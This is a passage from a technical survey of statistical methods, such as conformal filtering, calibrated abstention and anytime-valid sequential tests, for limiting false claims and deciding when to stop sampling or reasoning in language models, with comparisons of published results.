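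*SCOPE* (2026) reports the same pattern for language models that judge which of two responses is better and abstain when unsure. With up to 20% of the calibration labels flipped at random, the error rate stayed below the 10% target for all four judges on all three benchmarks. With 20% flipped, however, many of the systems abstained on almost every comparison.

*Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022), which claims to be the first analysis of the problem, left open whether conformal risk control tolerates wrong labels. The 2026 experiments suggest that filters with a risk limit can stay within it when the labeling mistakes are random. But a language model's mistakes probably follow patterns, such as accepting a popular misconception every time. Atabuzzaman and colleagues acknowledge that a systematic bias could make the threshold too lax, as in the example of the nine biographies,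 but they did not test this.

### Kinds of scorer

Scorers differ in the evidence they use and in how much computation they need.

Agreement scores, such as Mohri and Hashimoto's frequency score, require no reference text, but the model has to write several more answers.

Prompted confidence comes from asking a model directly about a claim. The model gives either a number or a one-word verdict, whose probability is used for the score. Atabuzzaman and colleagues use the second approach. They show the model its own claim and the image, ask whether the claim is true, and divide the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

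Entailment models are small classifiers that estimate whether a reference text supports a claim. They need a reference each time the filter runs. For images, Atabuzzaman and colleagues compare their score with that of CLIP, an external model that measures how well a text matches a picture.

Process reward models are trained to rate each step of a solution, so they suit reasoning better than biographies. Developers can compare these models by how much of the reasoning, counting from the start, the user can keep with each one. Probes are small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, and developers can train them on labels from a larger model. Developers can also combine several scorers, as Noh and colleagues do with a weighted average of three models.

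A model's judgement of its own claims can be more useful than an outside check. For LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of everyday scenes, a randomly chosen true claim scored higher than a randomly chosen false one 82% of the time with the model's own yes/no probability and 63% of the time with CLIP. The filter left 25% of descriptions empty with the yes/no probability and 57% with CLIP. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it left 0% and 42% empty, respectively.

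Filtering can remove more text even when the scorer ranks claims better overall. On the birds, cars and dogs, LLaVA-1.5's yes/no probability again separated true from false claims better than CLIP did, at 77% against 66%. Yet filtering left 78% of descriptions empty with LLaVA-1.5's scores, compared with 61% with CLIP's. This may be because the threshold depends mainly on the highest-scoring false claims, so a few of them can raise it even when the scorer ranks the other claims well.

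### Counting the calls

Mohri and Hashimoto's prompt gives the model the whole list of claims with one new answer at a time, so checking 12 claims against five new answers takes five calls instead of 60. Writing the new answers takes another five, which brings scoring to ten extra calls. Splitting and merging add one call each, for a total of 12. The prompt that splits the answer also asks for a confidence rating, so using that rating as the score requires no extra call.

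| Method of scoring 12 claims | Extra calls for scoring |
|---|---|
| Confidence rating given during splitting | 0 |
| Confidence rating for the whole list in a separate call | 1 |
| Five new answers, each compared with the whole list | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| Five new answers, each compared with one claim at a time | 5 + 60 = 65 |
| Five confidence ratings for each claim separately | 60 |
| Yes/no probability for each claim | 12, producing one token each |
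| Entailment model comparing each claim with one document | 12, using a small model |

Cherian and colleagues describe asking about each claim separately, which would take 65 calls, but the prompt they print takes a list of claims and so needs only ten. Chen and colleagues' prompt rates one claim at a time, so when they average five ratings per claim, 12 claims require 60 calls.

The delay is shorter than it would be if the 12 calls ran one after another. The five new answers do not depend on the first, so the model can write all six at once, and the five comparisons can also run in parallel. After the answers are complete, the user waits for one round each of splitting, comparing and merging. The developer still pays for all 12 calls, five of which produce full-length answers.

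### Testing the filter with reference texts

Chen and colleagues' March 2026 study is the broadest test of these choices. It covers retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds documents relevant to a question and gives them to the model. The researchers supplied a suitable reference text for every question so that search quality would not affect the filtering results.

They used the same three datasets as Mohri and Hashimoto, but with many more questions:

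- FActScore asks for biographies of 601 people, with each person's Wikipedia page as the reference. A subset covers 198 lesser-known people.
- MATH contains 12,446 competition problems, for which gpt-5-nano wrote summaries of the mathematics needed. Most tests used 1,050 of them.
- Natural Questions has 10,000 real search queries, with a long answer as the reference and a short one as the correct answer. Most tests used 1,000.

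The 13 open models came from the Qwen3, Llama 3, SmolLM2 and gpt-oss families and ranged from 135 million to 117 billion parameters. Reference texts improved the unfiltered answers across datasets and model sizes. When given a reference text, Qwen3-4B wrote biographies of lesser-known people about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1.

Factuality, the usual measure, counts empty answers as successes, so Chen and colleagues add four measures of usefulness. Suppose a filter is applied to 100 answers, emptying 50 and leaving a false claim in eight others. Before filtering, 80 answers contain enough correct information to answer the question; afterwards, 24 do.

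| Measure | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | answers with no false claim, including empty ones | 92% |
| Non-empty rate | answers with at least one claim left | 50% |
| Non-vacuous factuality | answers with no false claim, among those not empty | 84% |
| Sufficient correctness | answers with enough correct information to answer the question | 24% |
| Conditional sufficient correctness | the same, among answers that had enough before filtering | 30% |

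The last measure separates the filter's losses from the model's own failures, since a filter cannot restore information that the model never gave. Chen and colleagues report that this measure was consistently at least as high as ordinary sufficient correctness, which their formula guarantees because it divides the same number of successes by a smaller number of answers. The gap was wider for mathematics and search queries than for biographies, so more of the failures in those two tasks came from the original answers.

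gpt-5-nano judged sufficiency as well as factuality. The comparison with the two students covered only the factuality of claims in biographies, so the evidence for the usefulness scores and for the mathematics labels is weaker.

#### Empty answers and the choice of scorer

At strict targets, the filter met the factuality requirement largely by returning empty or uninformative answers. Every scorer that Chen and colleagues tested on biographies kept few true claims at those targets. The usual factuality measure does not capture this loss, because a system can score higher by deleting more claims.

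They also tried 16 ways of prompting a model for a confidence score, at targets from 75% to 95%. Numerical ratings worked better than true-or-false answers, and averaging several ratings helped. Asking the model to reason step by step or to highlight evidence gave no consistent benefit. Giving the scorer the reference text increased the share of true claims kept.

Larger scorers were not reliably better. Results improved with size among the Llama models, showed no clear pattern for SmolLM2 and got worse for Qwen3. At α = 0.05, Qwen3-0.6B preserved sufficient answers as well as Qwen3-32B, a model about 50 times its size. The gpt-oss model with 117 billion parameters did not consistently beat the one with 21 billion.

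#### Shifted data and inserted errors

When Chen and colleagues calibrated on Mohri and Hashimoto's GPT-4 answers, no type of scorer reliably met its target on answers from other models. Even the entailment scorers that met their targets on Qwen3-4B's answers did worse on Llama-3.2-3B's. For comparison, Chen and colleagues also calibrated on answers from the same open model that wrote the test answers. Both calibrations used 50 examples.

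The comparison changed the labeller as well as the model that wrote the answers. Mohri and Hashimoto had labelled their examples by hand, while gpt-5-nano labelled the new ones, so some of the drop may reflect a different standard of truth. A developer who reuses an old calibration set may make both changes at once.

In another test, they replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in each test answer with plausible false ones. gpt-5-nano wrote each replacement, then judged whether a language model might have made that mistake, and tried again if not. Factuality fell sharply as the share of inserted errors grew. On the mathematics problems, it dropped sharply even at 10%.

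Chen and colleagues then added such errors to the calibration set too, while keeping their share in the test answers at 25%. A 10% share in the calibration set was not enough to bring factuality back to the target, but a 25% share was, as the theorem predicts, because the two sets were exchangeable again. However, the filter left far more answers empty, since the scorers could not tell the inserted errors from true claims. Calibrating with 50% made the filter even stricter. A developer who expects such errors would have to guess how common they will be, and would lose a lot of text even if the guess were correct.

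#### Small entailment models

On biographies, an entailment model that compares each claim with the whole Wikipedia page matched or beat the prompted scorers. It uses DeBERTa, which has 184 million parameters. On mathematics, the prompted scorers kept more true claims and left fewer answers empty, but the entailment model did better on sufficient correctness with some models.

Chen and colleagues estimate the computation for processing 2,000 tokens, half of them in the prompt and half in the output.

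| Model | Active parameters | Trillions of operations | Compared with DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 184 million | 0.49 | 1 |
| RoBERTa | 356 million | 1.6 | 3 times |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.6 billion | 14.4 | 29 times |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.2 billion | 32.8 | 67 times |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 150 | 306 times |

They say that DeBERTa is more than 100 times as efficient as gpt-oss-20b, but these estimates give a factor of about 29 per call. If the prompted scorer averages five ratings per claim, as in some of their other experiments, the factor rises to about 147. The table may also underestimate the difference, because an entailment model reads its input without writing a response.

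### Do validators have to be large and slow?

*Thought calibration* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) argues that most conformal methods for language models are unsuitable for stopping generation while it runs, partly because they "require external LLM-based validation for scoring intermediate steps", which takes too long. This fairly describes the filters the paper cites, which relied on GPT-4 or GPT-3.5-Turbo and usually on five extra answers.

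The theorems allow any scorer, and later experiments show that one requiring little computation can work well. Chen and colleagues' best scorer for biographies had 184 million parameters, and Atabuzzaman and colleagues' scorer needed one token per claim from the model that had written the description. Labelling can be slow without delaying the user, because it ends before the filter goes into use. Wu and colleagues, for example, use a separate language model, Qwen 3 32B, to label the data on which they train their small probes.

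The objection is stronger for agreement scores, because each new answer to a hard problem may need its own reasoning trace, and repeating the check during generation would multiply the computation. Dependency graphs also still seem to need a capable model, since even GPT-4o had trouble with long solutions.

The evidence for small scorers also comes from easier tasks than scoring a half-finished solution. The entailment model had a suitable reference text for every claim, and the image model had access to the image. When a reasoning model works on a new problem, there is no reference text containing the answer, and its next step may correct the last one.

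## Sampling whole answers until enough have been drawn

Some methods let the model finish each answer before deciding whether to draw another, so they don't have to score half-finished solutions. They save computation by drawing fewer answers, but they can't shorten individual answers.

### Conformal Language Modeling

Quach and colleagues calibrated a rule of this kind in 2023. Their method returns a set of answers, which succeeds if at least one of them is acceptable. It repeats three steps:

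1. Draw a new answer from the model.
2. Reject the answer if its quality score is below λ₂ or if it resembles an answer already in the set by more than λ₁. Otherwise, add it to the set.
3. Stop if the set's confidence score has reached λ₃, or if the model has drawn 20 answers.

Higher quality and confidence scores mean more trust. Suppose the question is where an obscure botanist taught, λ₂ is 0.10, λ₃ is 0.60, and the set's confidence score is the sum of its members' quality scores. The first draw, "Bergen", scores 0.30 and enters the set. The second, "Oslo", scores 0.05, which is below λ₂, so it is rejected. The third is "Bergen" again and is rejected as a duplicate. The fourth, "Trondheim", scores 0.35 and brings the total to 0.65. This is above λ₃, so sampling stops and the user gets Bergen and Trondheim.

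If every draw had the same known chance p of being acceptable, we could decide when to stop without labels. The chance that k independent draws all fail is (1−p)ᵏ, so with p = 0.3, seven draws bring it below a target error rate α of 10%. In practice p is unknown and differs between questions, so Quach and colleagues calibrate the three thresholds together with Learn then Test. They use one part of the labelled data to find promising combinations of thresholds and order them by how likely they are to pass. They then run fixed-sequence tests on another part, using binomial p-values. From the combinations that pass, they pick one that gives small sets and makes few draws after the first acceptable answer.

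With probability at least 1−δ over the calibration set, at least 1−α of future sets contain an acceptable answer. Learn then Test requires independence, so the guarantee does not cover conversations where each prompt depends on the last. The cap of 20 draws limits how strict the target can be. If 20 draws contain no acceptable answer for a quarter of the questions, no choice of thresholds can bring the failure rate below 25%.

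Quach and colleagues tested the method on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, with δ = 0.05 and 100 random splits of the data. The average failure rate was often close to the target and never above it. LLaMA-13B answered the trivia questions, and scores based on its own probabilities gave sets that were, averaged over the targets, less than half the size of those from counting draws. On the two tasks with longer texts, counting draws gave sets of competitive size.

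A set that meets the guarantee can still be hard to use. For one news story about boat debris off the Oregon coast, the method kept eight similar summaries, and only the last, from the 19th draw, was acceptable. That summary had the second-lowest quality score of the eight, so a reader who trusted the scores would have chosen a different one.

### Does each step need a verifier?

Wu and colleagues argue that this method is unsuitable for deciding during generation when to stop, partly because each step "requires an external verifier". The algorithm does not support the claim about the verifier.

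| Function | How Quach and colleagues compute it | When it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of an answer | the model's own probability for the text, adjusted for length | calibration and use |
| Similarity of two answers | ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences | calibration and use |
| Confidence in the set | the number of draws, or the highest or summed quality | calibration and use |
| Acceptability of an answer | comparison with a human reference | calibration only |

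Only the last function resembles an external verifier. For the X-ray reports, it used a separate model, CheXbert, to check whether the generated report and a radiologist's report had the same 14 labels. Users never wait for this check, because while the method is in use, every sampling decision depends on probabilities the generating model has already computed and a word comparison that takes almost no time.

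An optional extension comes closer to Wu and colleagues' description. It highlights the sentences in the set that are likely to be correct on their own, but it plays no part in deciding when to stop sampling. It worked better with a separate classifier than with the language model's probabilities. For news summaries, the classifier was a large entailment model.

Wu and colleagues also object that the method may add or remove text at any point. But in the algorithm, the set of answers only grows, because an answer that fails a check is never added. Their stronger objection is that the method works only with whole answers, so it can stop before drawing another answer but can't stop partway through one.

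The guarantee still covers correctness only as the labels define it. In one X-ray example, the method stopped after a third report that CheXbert's labels marked as correct. The report placed some scarring in the right lung, while the radiologist's report described it in both lungs and at the left base. The labels missed the difference because none of the 14 distinguishes left from right. Quach and colleagues prove that an overly strict check preserves the guarantee, as with claim labels, but that result does not cover a lax check like this one.

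### A different threshold for each question

In *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, a CVPR paper, Ye, Pan and Li (2026) also return sets of answers, but they fix the number of draws in advance. A validator gives each answer a doubt score, and the method keeps answers that score at or below a threshold that depends on the question. Because this filtering happens after all the answers have been drawn, it doesn't reduce the number of draws.

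The threshold comes from the same kind of quantile regression that Cherian and colleagues used for deleting claims. Here the regression predicts the success score, which is the lowest doubt score among the correct answers in a pool. Hard questions get looser thresholds, because keeping more answers makes the set more likely to contain a correct one. Claim filters do the reverse, since they become safer by deleting more.

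Ye and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, using five answers per problem from Llama-3-8B and α = 0.05. They sorted the problems into five groups by difficulty.

| Method | Sets with a right answer | Same, in the worst group | Answers per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top K answers, same K for every problem | 96.4% | 86.5% | 1.00 |
| Single threshold | 95.1% | 79.9% | 4.73 |
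| Question-dependent threshold, shortened set | 94.8% | 88.5% | 2.35 |
| Question-dependent threshold, full set and safety margin | 95.2% | 88.8% | 4.59 |

The new method does considerably better than a single threshold on the hardest group. But the simplest baseline, which returned one answer per problem, was right more often overall than any of the thresholds and trailed the new method by only about two points in the worst group.

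The theorem's guarantee also does not apply to the shortened version, which drops every answer the model drew after the best-scoring one and so may discard a right answer. On trivia questions with a target of 80%, 76.2% of the shortened sets contained a right answer, compared with 80.1% of the full sets with a safety margin.

Wu and colleagues' complaint about external verifiers applies much more to this later method. For reasoning problems, Ye and colleagues score every answer with a separate model, such as a 72-billion-parameter reward model about nine times the size of the model that writes the answers.

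### Weighting the votes and abstaining

A user usually wants one answer instead of a set. The common way to get one from several draws is self-consistency, in which the model writes several reasoning traces and the system returns the most frequent final answer. In *Pause and Reflect* (Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026), answers from better traces count for more, and the system abstains if the top answer's share of the total weight is too small.

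The model writes 16 traces for each question. Each trace gets a quality score from a reward model, a language model acting as judge, or the generating model's own probabilities, and the weight of its vote grows exponentially with that score. Gu and colleagues use conformal risk control to calibrate the minimum vote share an answer needs for the system to give it rather than abstain. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct answer or an abstention. Raising the threshold can only turn answers into abstentions, so it never increases the loss. With 200 calibration questions and α = 0.1, the rule allows at most 19 wrong answers on those questions.

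The main result is 90.1% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 82.3% for majority voting, using a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters. The 90.1% covers only the questions the method answered, while majority voting answers every question. The last two columns below are calculated from the reported accuracy and share of questions answered.

| Rule | Questions answered | Accuracy on those | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
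|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 82.3% | 82% | 18% |
| Weighted vote | 100% | 87.4% | 87% | 13% |
| Majority vote with abstention | 84% | 89.6% | 75% | 9% |
| Weighted vote with abstention | 95% | 90.1% | 86% | 9% |

Weighting accounts for about five of the eight points gained, and abstention for the rest. Abstention removes some right answers along with the wrong ones, so the system that abstains gives slightly fewer right answers in total than the weighted vote alone. Abstaining is better only if a wrong answer is worse than no answer.

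How much abstention improves accuracy depends on how well the vote share separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose 70% of winning answers are right, and 90% of the right ones but only 40% of the wrong ones pass the threshold. The system then answers 63% of questions correctly and 12% incorrectly, so its accuracy on the questions it answers is 63/75, or 84%. If right and wrong answers passed equally often, accuracy would stay at 70% however strict the threshold. On HotpotQA, where questions require combining facts from several documents, Gu and colleagues found only a small gap between the vote shares of right and wrong answers, and abstention helped little.

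The large benefit of weighting on GSM8K was also unusual. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 53.6% with a majority vote and 53.4% with a weighted one. However, at α = 0.1, weighting let the system answer 55% of those problems instead of 50%, with slightly lower accuracy. For the stronger Qwen3-14B, weighting brought little or no benefit.

### Evidence that stays valid under constant checking

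Gu and colleagues' system always writes 16 traces, even if the first eight agree. It could write fewer by checking the votes after every draw and stopping once the leading answer is far enough ahead. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) describes earlier rules of this type, including one from 2023 that estimates the probability that the leading answer is the model's most frequent answer and stops when that probability is high enough.

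Checking after every draw would invalidate an ordinary test, because each check is another chance of a false alarm. An e-process, a running measure of evidence against a hypothesis, stays valid however often it is checked.

The total behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets on each new observation. If the hypothesis is true, the odds are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler cannot make a profit on average, whatever the betting strategy and whenever the gambler stops. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 1/δ. If the probability of reaching it were above δ, the average final amount would exceed δ × 1/δ = 1, which is impossible. The rule "stop when the total reaches 1/δ" therefore raises a false alarm with probability at most δ over the whole run. This result is called Ville's inequality. Here the probability is over the random draws for one question, not over the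 draw of a calibration set.

For voting, the hypothesis might be that the model gives a certain answer at most half the time. One possible bet multiplies the total by 1.5 when a new draw agrees with that answer and by 0.5 when it doesn't. If the true frequency is exactly one half, the average factor is 1. With δ = 0.1, the total has to reach 10. Six agreements in a row are enough, since 1.5⁶ is about 11.4. If one draw disagrees, eight agreements are needed. The bets can also be on successive steps within one answer.

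### Certified stopping

*Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (Singh and Chowdhury, 2026) applies this idea to a vote in which the possible answers are not known beforehand. Its method, e-RWSC, starts a separate e-process whenever a new answer appears. That answer's total starts at 1 and changes with every later draw.

Testing many answers would raise the chance of wrongly certifying one, so the system divides δ among the answers. The first to appear gets 1/2 of δ, the second 1/6, the third 1/12 and the jth 1/(j(j+1)). These fractions never add up to more than 1, however many answers appear. With δ = 0.1, the first answer's total must reach 20, the second's 60 and the third's 120. Sampling stops as soon as any answer reaches its limit, and the system certifies that the model gives that answer more than half the time. If none reaches its limit within the budget,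 the system chooses an answer by weighted vote, without a certificate.

A reward model helps set the size of the bets. Each bet must be fixed before the next draw, but it can depend on anything seen earlier. A poor reward model leads to poorly sized bets, so certification takes longer, but the error bound still holds. With Singh and Chowdhury's settings, each agreement multiplies the total by at most 1.8, so certification requires at least seven identical answers.

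The number of draws adapts to the question. If the model gives its favourite answer with probability θ, certification takes roughly

ln(1/δ) / [θ ln(2θ) + (1−θ) ln(2(1−θ))]

draws when δ is small. At δ = 0.1 the formula gives about 6 draws for θ = 0.9 and about 114 for θ = 0.6, before the correction for testing several answers. If no answer has a majority, the method will usually spend its whole budget.

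Singh and Chowdhury compared e-RWSC with several other rules, including CITE and Wald's classical sequential test. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) certifies that an answer chosen in advance is the model's most frequent one, even if it falls short of a majority. The error bound of Wald's test does not hold here because the leading answer can change during the run. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B on 500 MATH problems, with at most 512 draws per problem.

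| Rule | Average draws | Accuracy, all problems | Problems stopped early | Accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted vote on all draws | 512 | 77.8% | none | – |
| e-RWSC | 196 | 78.0% | 65.2% | 94.5% |
| CITE | 125 | 77.4% | 85.8% | 83.7% |
| Wald's test, weighted vote | 18 | 76.4% | 100% | 76.4% |

e-RWSC saved 62% of the draws without losing accuracy. Its higher accuracy on the problems it stopped early partly reflects its stricter criterion, since it left more of the hard problems uncertified. The certificate is also expensive. Wald's test, which has no valid guarantee in this setting, used less than a tenth of the draws and lost only 1.6 points of accuracy.

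With a budget of 24 draws, e-RWSC used 15.6 on average and answered 74.4% of problems correctly, compared with 74.2% for a weighted vote on all 24. Of the answers e-RWSC certified, 99.2% were correct. This fell to 94.5% with the larger budget, which allows enough draws to certify answers with narrower majorities.

### The most frequent answer may be wrong

The correct answer to the museum problem was $117, but the worked solution reached $127 because of a multiplication error. If a model made that error nine times out of ten, e-RWSC would probably certify $127 within about ten draws. The certificate would be valid, because the model does give $127 most of the time, and further draws would only strengthen the evidence for that.

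Singh and Chowdhury state this limit, and Ota and colleagues say their own guarantee is distinct from correctness. In the experiment with 512 draws, Singh and Chowdhury estimated each answer's true frequency from all the draws and found no false certifications at any δ up to 0.40. Yet 5.5% of the certified answers, about 18 of 326, were wrong. On these problems the test worked as intended, but the model's majority answer was incorrect.

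*Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) makes the same distinction. If the right answer is the model's single most frequent one, the error rate of a vote falls exponentially with the number of draws, but if a wrong answer is the most frequent, more draws make it more likely to win.

An e-process on votes needs no labels and does not assume that future questions resemble past ones. Its guarantee applies to each question separately, provided that the draws are independent, but it only concerns how often the model gives each answer. The calibrated rules of Quach and colleagues and of Gu and colleagues give guarantees about correctness, as the labels define it, but they need labelled questions from the same source as future ones, and their guarantees hold only on average over questions.

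A sequential test can address correctness on a single question, but unlike Conformal Language Modeling, it needs a validity check on every draw while in use. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, tests whether the share of invalid answers to a question is below a chosen limit. The test classifies the question as feasible, infeasible or undecided, and the system abstains in the last two cases.

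The method can also need many draws. After n draws, Mohandas's bound adds √(ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ)/(2n)) to the observed share of invalid answers. With a 10% limit and δ = 0.05, even a question with no invalid answers needs about 300 draws before the bound falls below the limit. The system then returns the next answer the model generates. If the validity check is reliable, returning the first answer that passes it would take much less computation.

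## Why a calibrated filter does not give a stopping rule

A reasoning model can generate thousands of tokens for a single answer, so a developer might hope to run a calibrated filter during generation and stop at the first step the filter rejects.

Wu and colleagues object that the filters need slow external validators. They also point out that most of these methods work on finished text and are "not calibrated to be used as decision rules for iterative testing".

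The objection combines several difficulties, some of which are easier to remove than others.

| Obstacle | Kind | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Some scores need text the model has not written yet | implementation | a score that uses only the text so far |
| Deleting a false step does not change later text built on it | structural | stopping before the model writes that text, or having the model rewrite it |
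| A threshold set for one check fails when reused at every step | structural | calibrating the whole stopping policy |
| "No false claim kept" is not "stopping now loses nothing" | structural | a different loss, with different labels |
| Scoring takes time | implementation | a cheaper score |

### Scores that look ahead and scores that take too long

Several filter scores cannot be computed partway through an answer. Mohri and Hashimoto's ordinal score for the jth of n claims is n − j, which requires knowing how many claims there will be. The descendant weighting of Rubin-Toles and colleagues uses the scores of later steps. The frequency score needs five other complete answers, so the model would have to generate all five in order to stop one answer early.

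A developer can instead choose a score that uses only the text so far. Emmenegger and colleagues have GPT-4o rate each claim given the question and the claims before it, then multiply the ratings. Three claims rated 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60 give the text a trust score of about 0.51 as soon as the third claim is complete. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, count phrases that suggest a question lacks necessary information, such as "without the details", and divide the count by the number of tokens so far. Such scores are based on less evidence than a filter has. If the model corrects a mistake two steps later, a score computed at the mistake can't reflect the correction.

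The time needed for scoring also varies. Xie and colleagues search the text for their phrases every 250 tokens and need no second model. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, interrupt the reasoning and request a provisional answer. In one of their examples, six provisional answers added 28 tokens to 768 tokens of reasoning, or less than 4%. The overhead is this small only if the software can reuse its stored calculations for the text so far. Otherwise it must process that text again for every check and every time reasoning resumes, which adds about 3,300 input tokens in this example, plus the question each time.

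Slow validators can still run during generation, but they leave little to gain from stopping early. In their work on inference-time conformal reasoning, Wang and colleagues used the same graph-building and scoring steps to prune finished solutions and to stop unfinished ones. On GSM8K, stopping reduced token use by 8% for Llama-3.1-8B and by 1% for a small DeepSeek model. Llama's average time per problem fell from 68 to 62 seconds.

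### What deletion leaves behind

In the museum problem, the last two steps relied on the wrong total for the adults' tickets, $55 instead of $45. A filter with a dependency graph can delete all three steps, but it can't make the model redo the calculation with $45. By the time the filter runs, the developer has also paid to generate the two steps after the mistake.

A better scorer doesn't solve this, because even a perfect one could only identify which parts of the finished solution to remove. Emmenegger and colleagues similarly point out that editing a sample afterwards doesn't make the model more likely to write a useful answer.

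Stopping at the false step would avoid generating the later ones, if the score crosses the threshold in time. But it would not produce the correct answer of $117 either. The model would have to rewrite the step to get that answer, which raises a separate calibration problem.

### One check or twenty

Suppose a developer calibrates a stopping threshold on scores taken at one point in each trace, and 5% of the traces that should continue fail the check. The deployed rule applies the same threshold at 20 points in each trace. If the checks are independent, a trace that should continue passes all of them with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the rule stops about 64% of such traces.

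| Number of independent checks | Chance of at least one false stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

Neighbouring checks cover nearly the same text, so in practice they are seldom independent. The false-stop rate would stay at 5% if all 20 checks always agreed, and would reach 100% if no two ever failed on the same trace. Calibration at a single point doesn't show where the system lies between these extremes.

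One remedy is the Šidák correction, which lowers the error rate allowed for each check to 1 − (1−α)^(1/m) for m checks. With α = 0.05 and 20 checks, each check may fail only 0.26% of the time. Xie and colleagues use this correction in one of their two rules, which stops generation when phrases expressing uncertainty appear at an unusually high rate. They note that the correction assumes independence, is often too strict for correlated checks, and requires the maximum number of checks in advance. Since the length of a trace isn't known in advance, they used the median length of their calibration traces, and they describe the result as a practical approximation.

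In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) monitored AI agents, systems that carry out a task through a series of actions, with a verifier that estimated the chance of success after each action. One rule stopped a run if the estimate ever fell below α. On HotpotQA with α = 0.4, it stopped 60% of the runs that would have succeeded, when the target was at most 40%. Calibrating the verifier's estimates to match observed success rates did not reliably keep the false-stop rate within the target either. Knowing how often runs with a given score succeed doesn't tell us how often successful runs get a low score after a given action, let alone at any point in the run.

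Wang and colleagues found a similar problem when they applied claim-level scores during the generation of a reasoning graph. This baseline missed its target in five of six tests. On MATH with α = 0.1, only 62% of its outputs contained no false claim. Scoring the whole graph by its most doubtful claim missed the target in one of six tests, where 93.8% of outputs contained no false claim against a target of 95%.

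However, Wu and colleagues' objection about repeated testing is too broad. Mohri and Hashimoto calibrate on one safe threshold per answer, which already covers all the claims in that answer together. If the score uses only the text so far, a developer can stop at the first claim the filter would delete and return everything before it. Every returned claim would also have survived the filter, so the chance of returning a false one is no higher than with the filter. This stopping rule is valid, but its guarantee is of little use for deciding when to stop.

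### The filter controls a different event

Suppose an answer has 12 claims and the filter keeps each with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The filter then keeps 9.6 claims on average, while a rule that stops at the first claim the filter would delete returns only about 3.7. The loss is worse when the last step contains the answer.

One of Dong and colleagues' recorded traces shows the difference. They asked Qwen3-32B for Allen's age in ten years, given that Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162. The answer is 109, and the model reasoned for 1,060 tokens. Its provisional answers were:

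| Reasoning tokens | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

Stopping at 256 tokens would return the wrong answer, 112, even if every sentence up to that point were true. Stopping at 512 tokens returns the right answer, even if the trace contains an earlier mistake that the model has since corrected. A guarantee about false claims is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for stopping safely.

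Rules that stop generation define failure differently:

| Method | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|
| Mohri and Hashimoto | the kept text contains a false claim |
| Wu and colleagues, consistency version | stopping gives a different result from full reasoning |
| Dong and colleagues | full reasoning gives the right answer, but the early answer is wrong |
| Xie and colleagues | the rule stops on an answerable question |
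| Sadhuka and colleagues | the rule stops a run that would have succeeded |

Dong and colleagues call their failure rate the lost-correct risk. It excludes questions the model would have got wrong anyway, so it isolates the harm done by stopping. Early stopping loses some right answers but gains others that the model would later have abandoned, so accuracy cannot fall by more than the lost-correct risk.

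A filter's calibration set isn't enough to measure this risk, because labels on separate claims don't show what the model would have answered at each possible stopping point. The developer has to collect those provisional answers and compare them with the correct answer or with the model's own final one.

### Calibrating the whole stopping policy

The repeated-check problem disappears if calibration treats a complete trace as one example and judges everything the rule would do to it. Xie and colleagues do this in their second rule, where higher scores mean more doubt:

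1. Let the model finish its reasoning on n answerable questions.
2. Compute the score at every check, and record the highest score in each trace.
3. Sort these n maximum scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold λ.
4. On a new question, stop the first time the score exceeds λ.

The rule stops somewhere in a trace if and only if the trace's highest score exceeds λ. If the new trace is exchangeable with the calibration traces, the rank argument shows that this happens with probability at most α. This holds however the checks depend on one another, and even if the traces differ in length.

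Checking the score more often can catch a problem earlier, but it also raises the threshold that the score must cross. If each score were an independent, uniformly random number between 0 and 1, a 5% overall error rate would need a threshold of 0.95 for one check and about 0.997 for 20 checks.

Using the maximum also solves a problem with scores that rise and fall, which can cross the threshold and come back. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues add a penalty for every new step so that the score of their reasoning graph never falls as the graph grows. The highest score so far needs no penalty because it can never fall.

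Sadhuka and colleagues use the same maximum, calibrated only on successful runs, to certify a threshold that meets the target with probability at least 1−δ over the calibration set. With 100 such runs and α = 0.1, the average guarantee uses the 91st smallest maximum, while certification at δ = 0.05 uses the 96th. At these values of α and δ, certification needs at least 29 successful runs to give a usable threshold. On HotpotQA at a target of 40%, a certified threshold on the verifier's scores stopped 12% of successful runs but only 36% of unsuccessful ones. A score learned from the whole sequence of verifier scores stopped 31% of successful runs and 78% of unsuccessful ones.

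Learn then Test can calibrate a whole policy too. For each candidate threshold, the developer applies the complete rule to every trace and records one loss per trace. The developer must still correct for testing several thresholds, but not for the number of checks within a trace. In *Conformal Thinking*, Wang and colleagues likewise define the risk as a function of the exit threshold. According to Campos and colleagues, Schuster and colleagues had already used Learn then Test in 2022 to decide how much of a model's computation to run for each token, with a guarantee on output quality.

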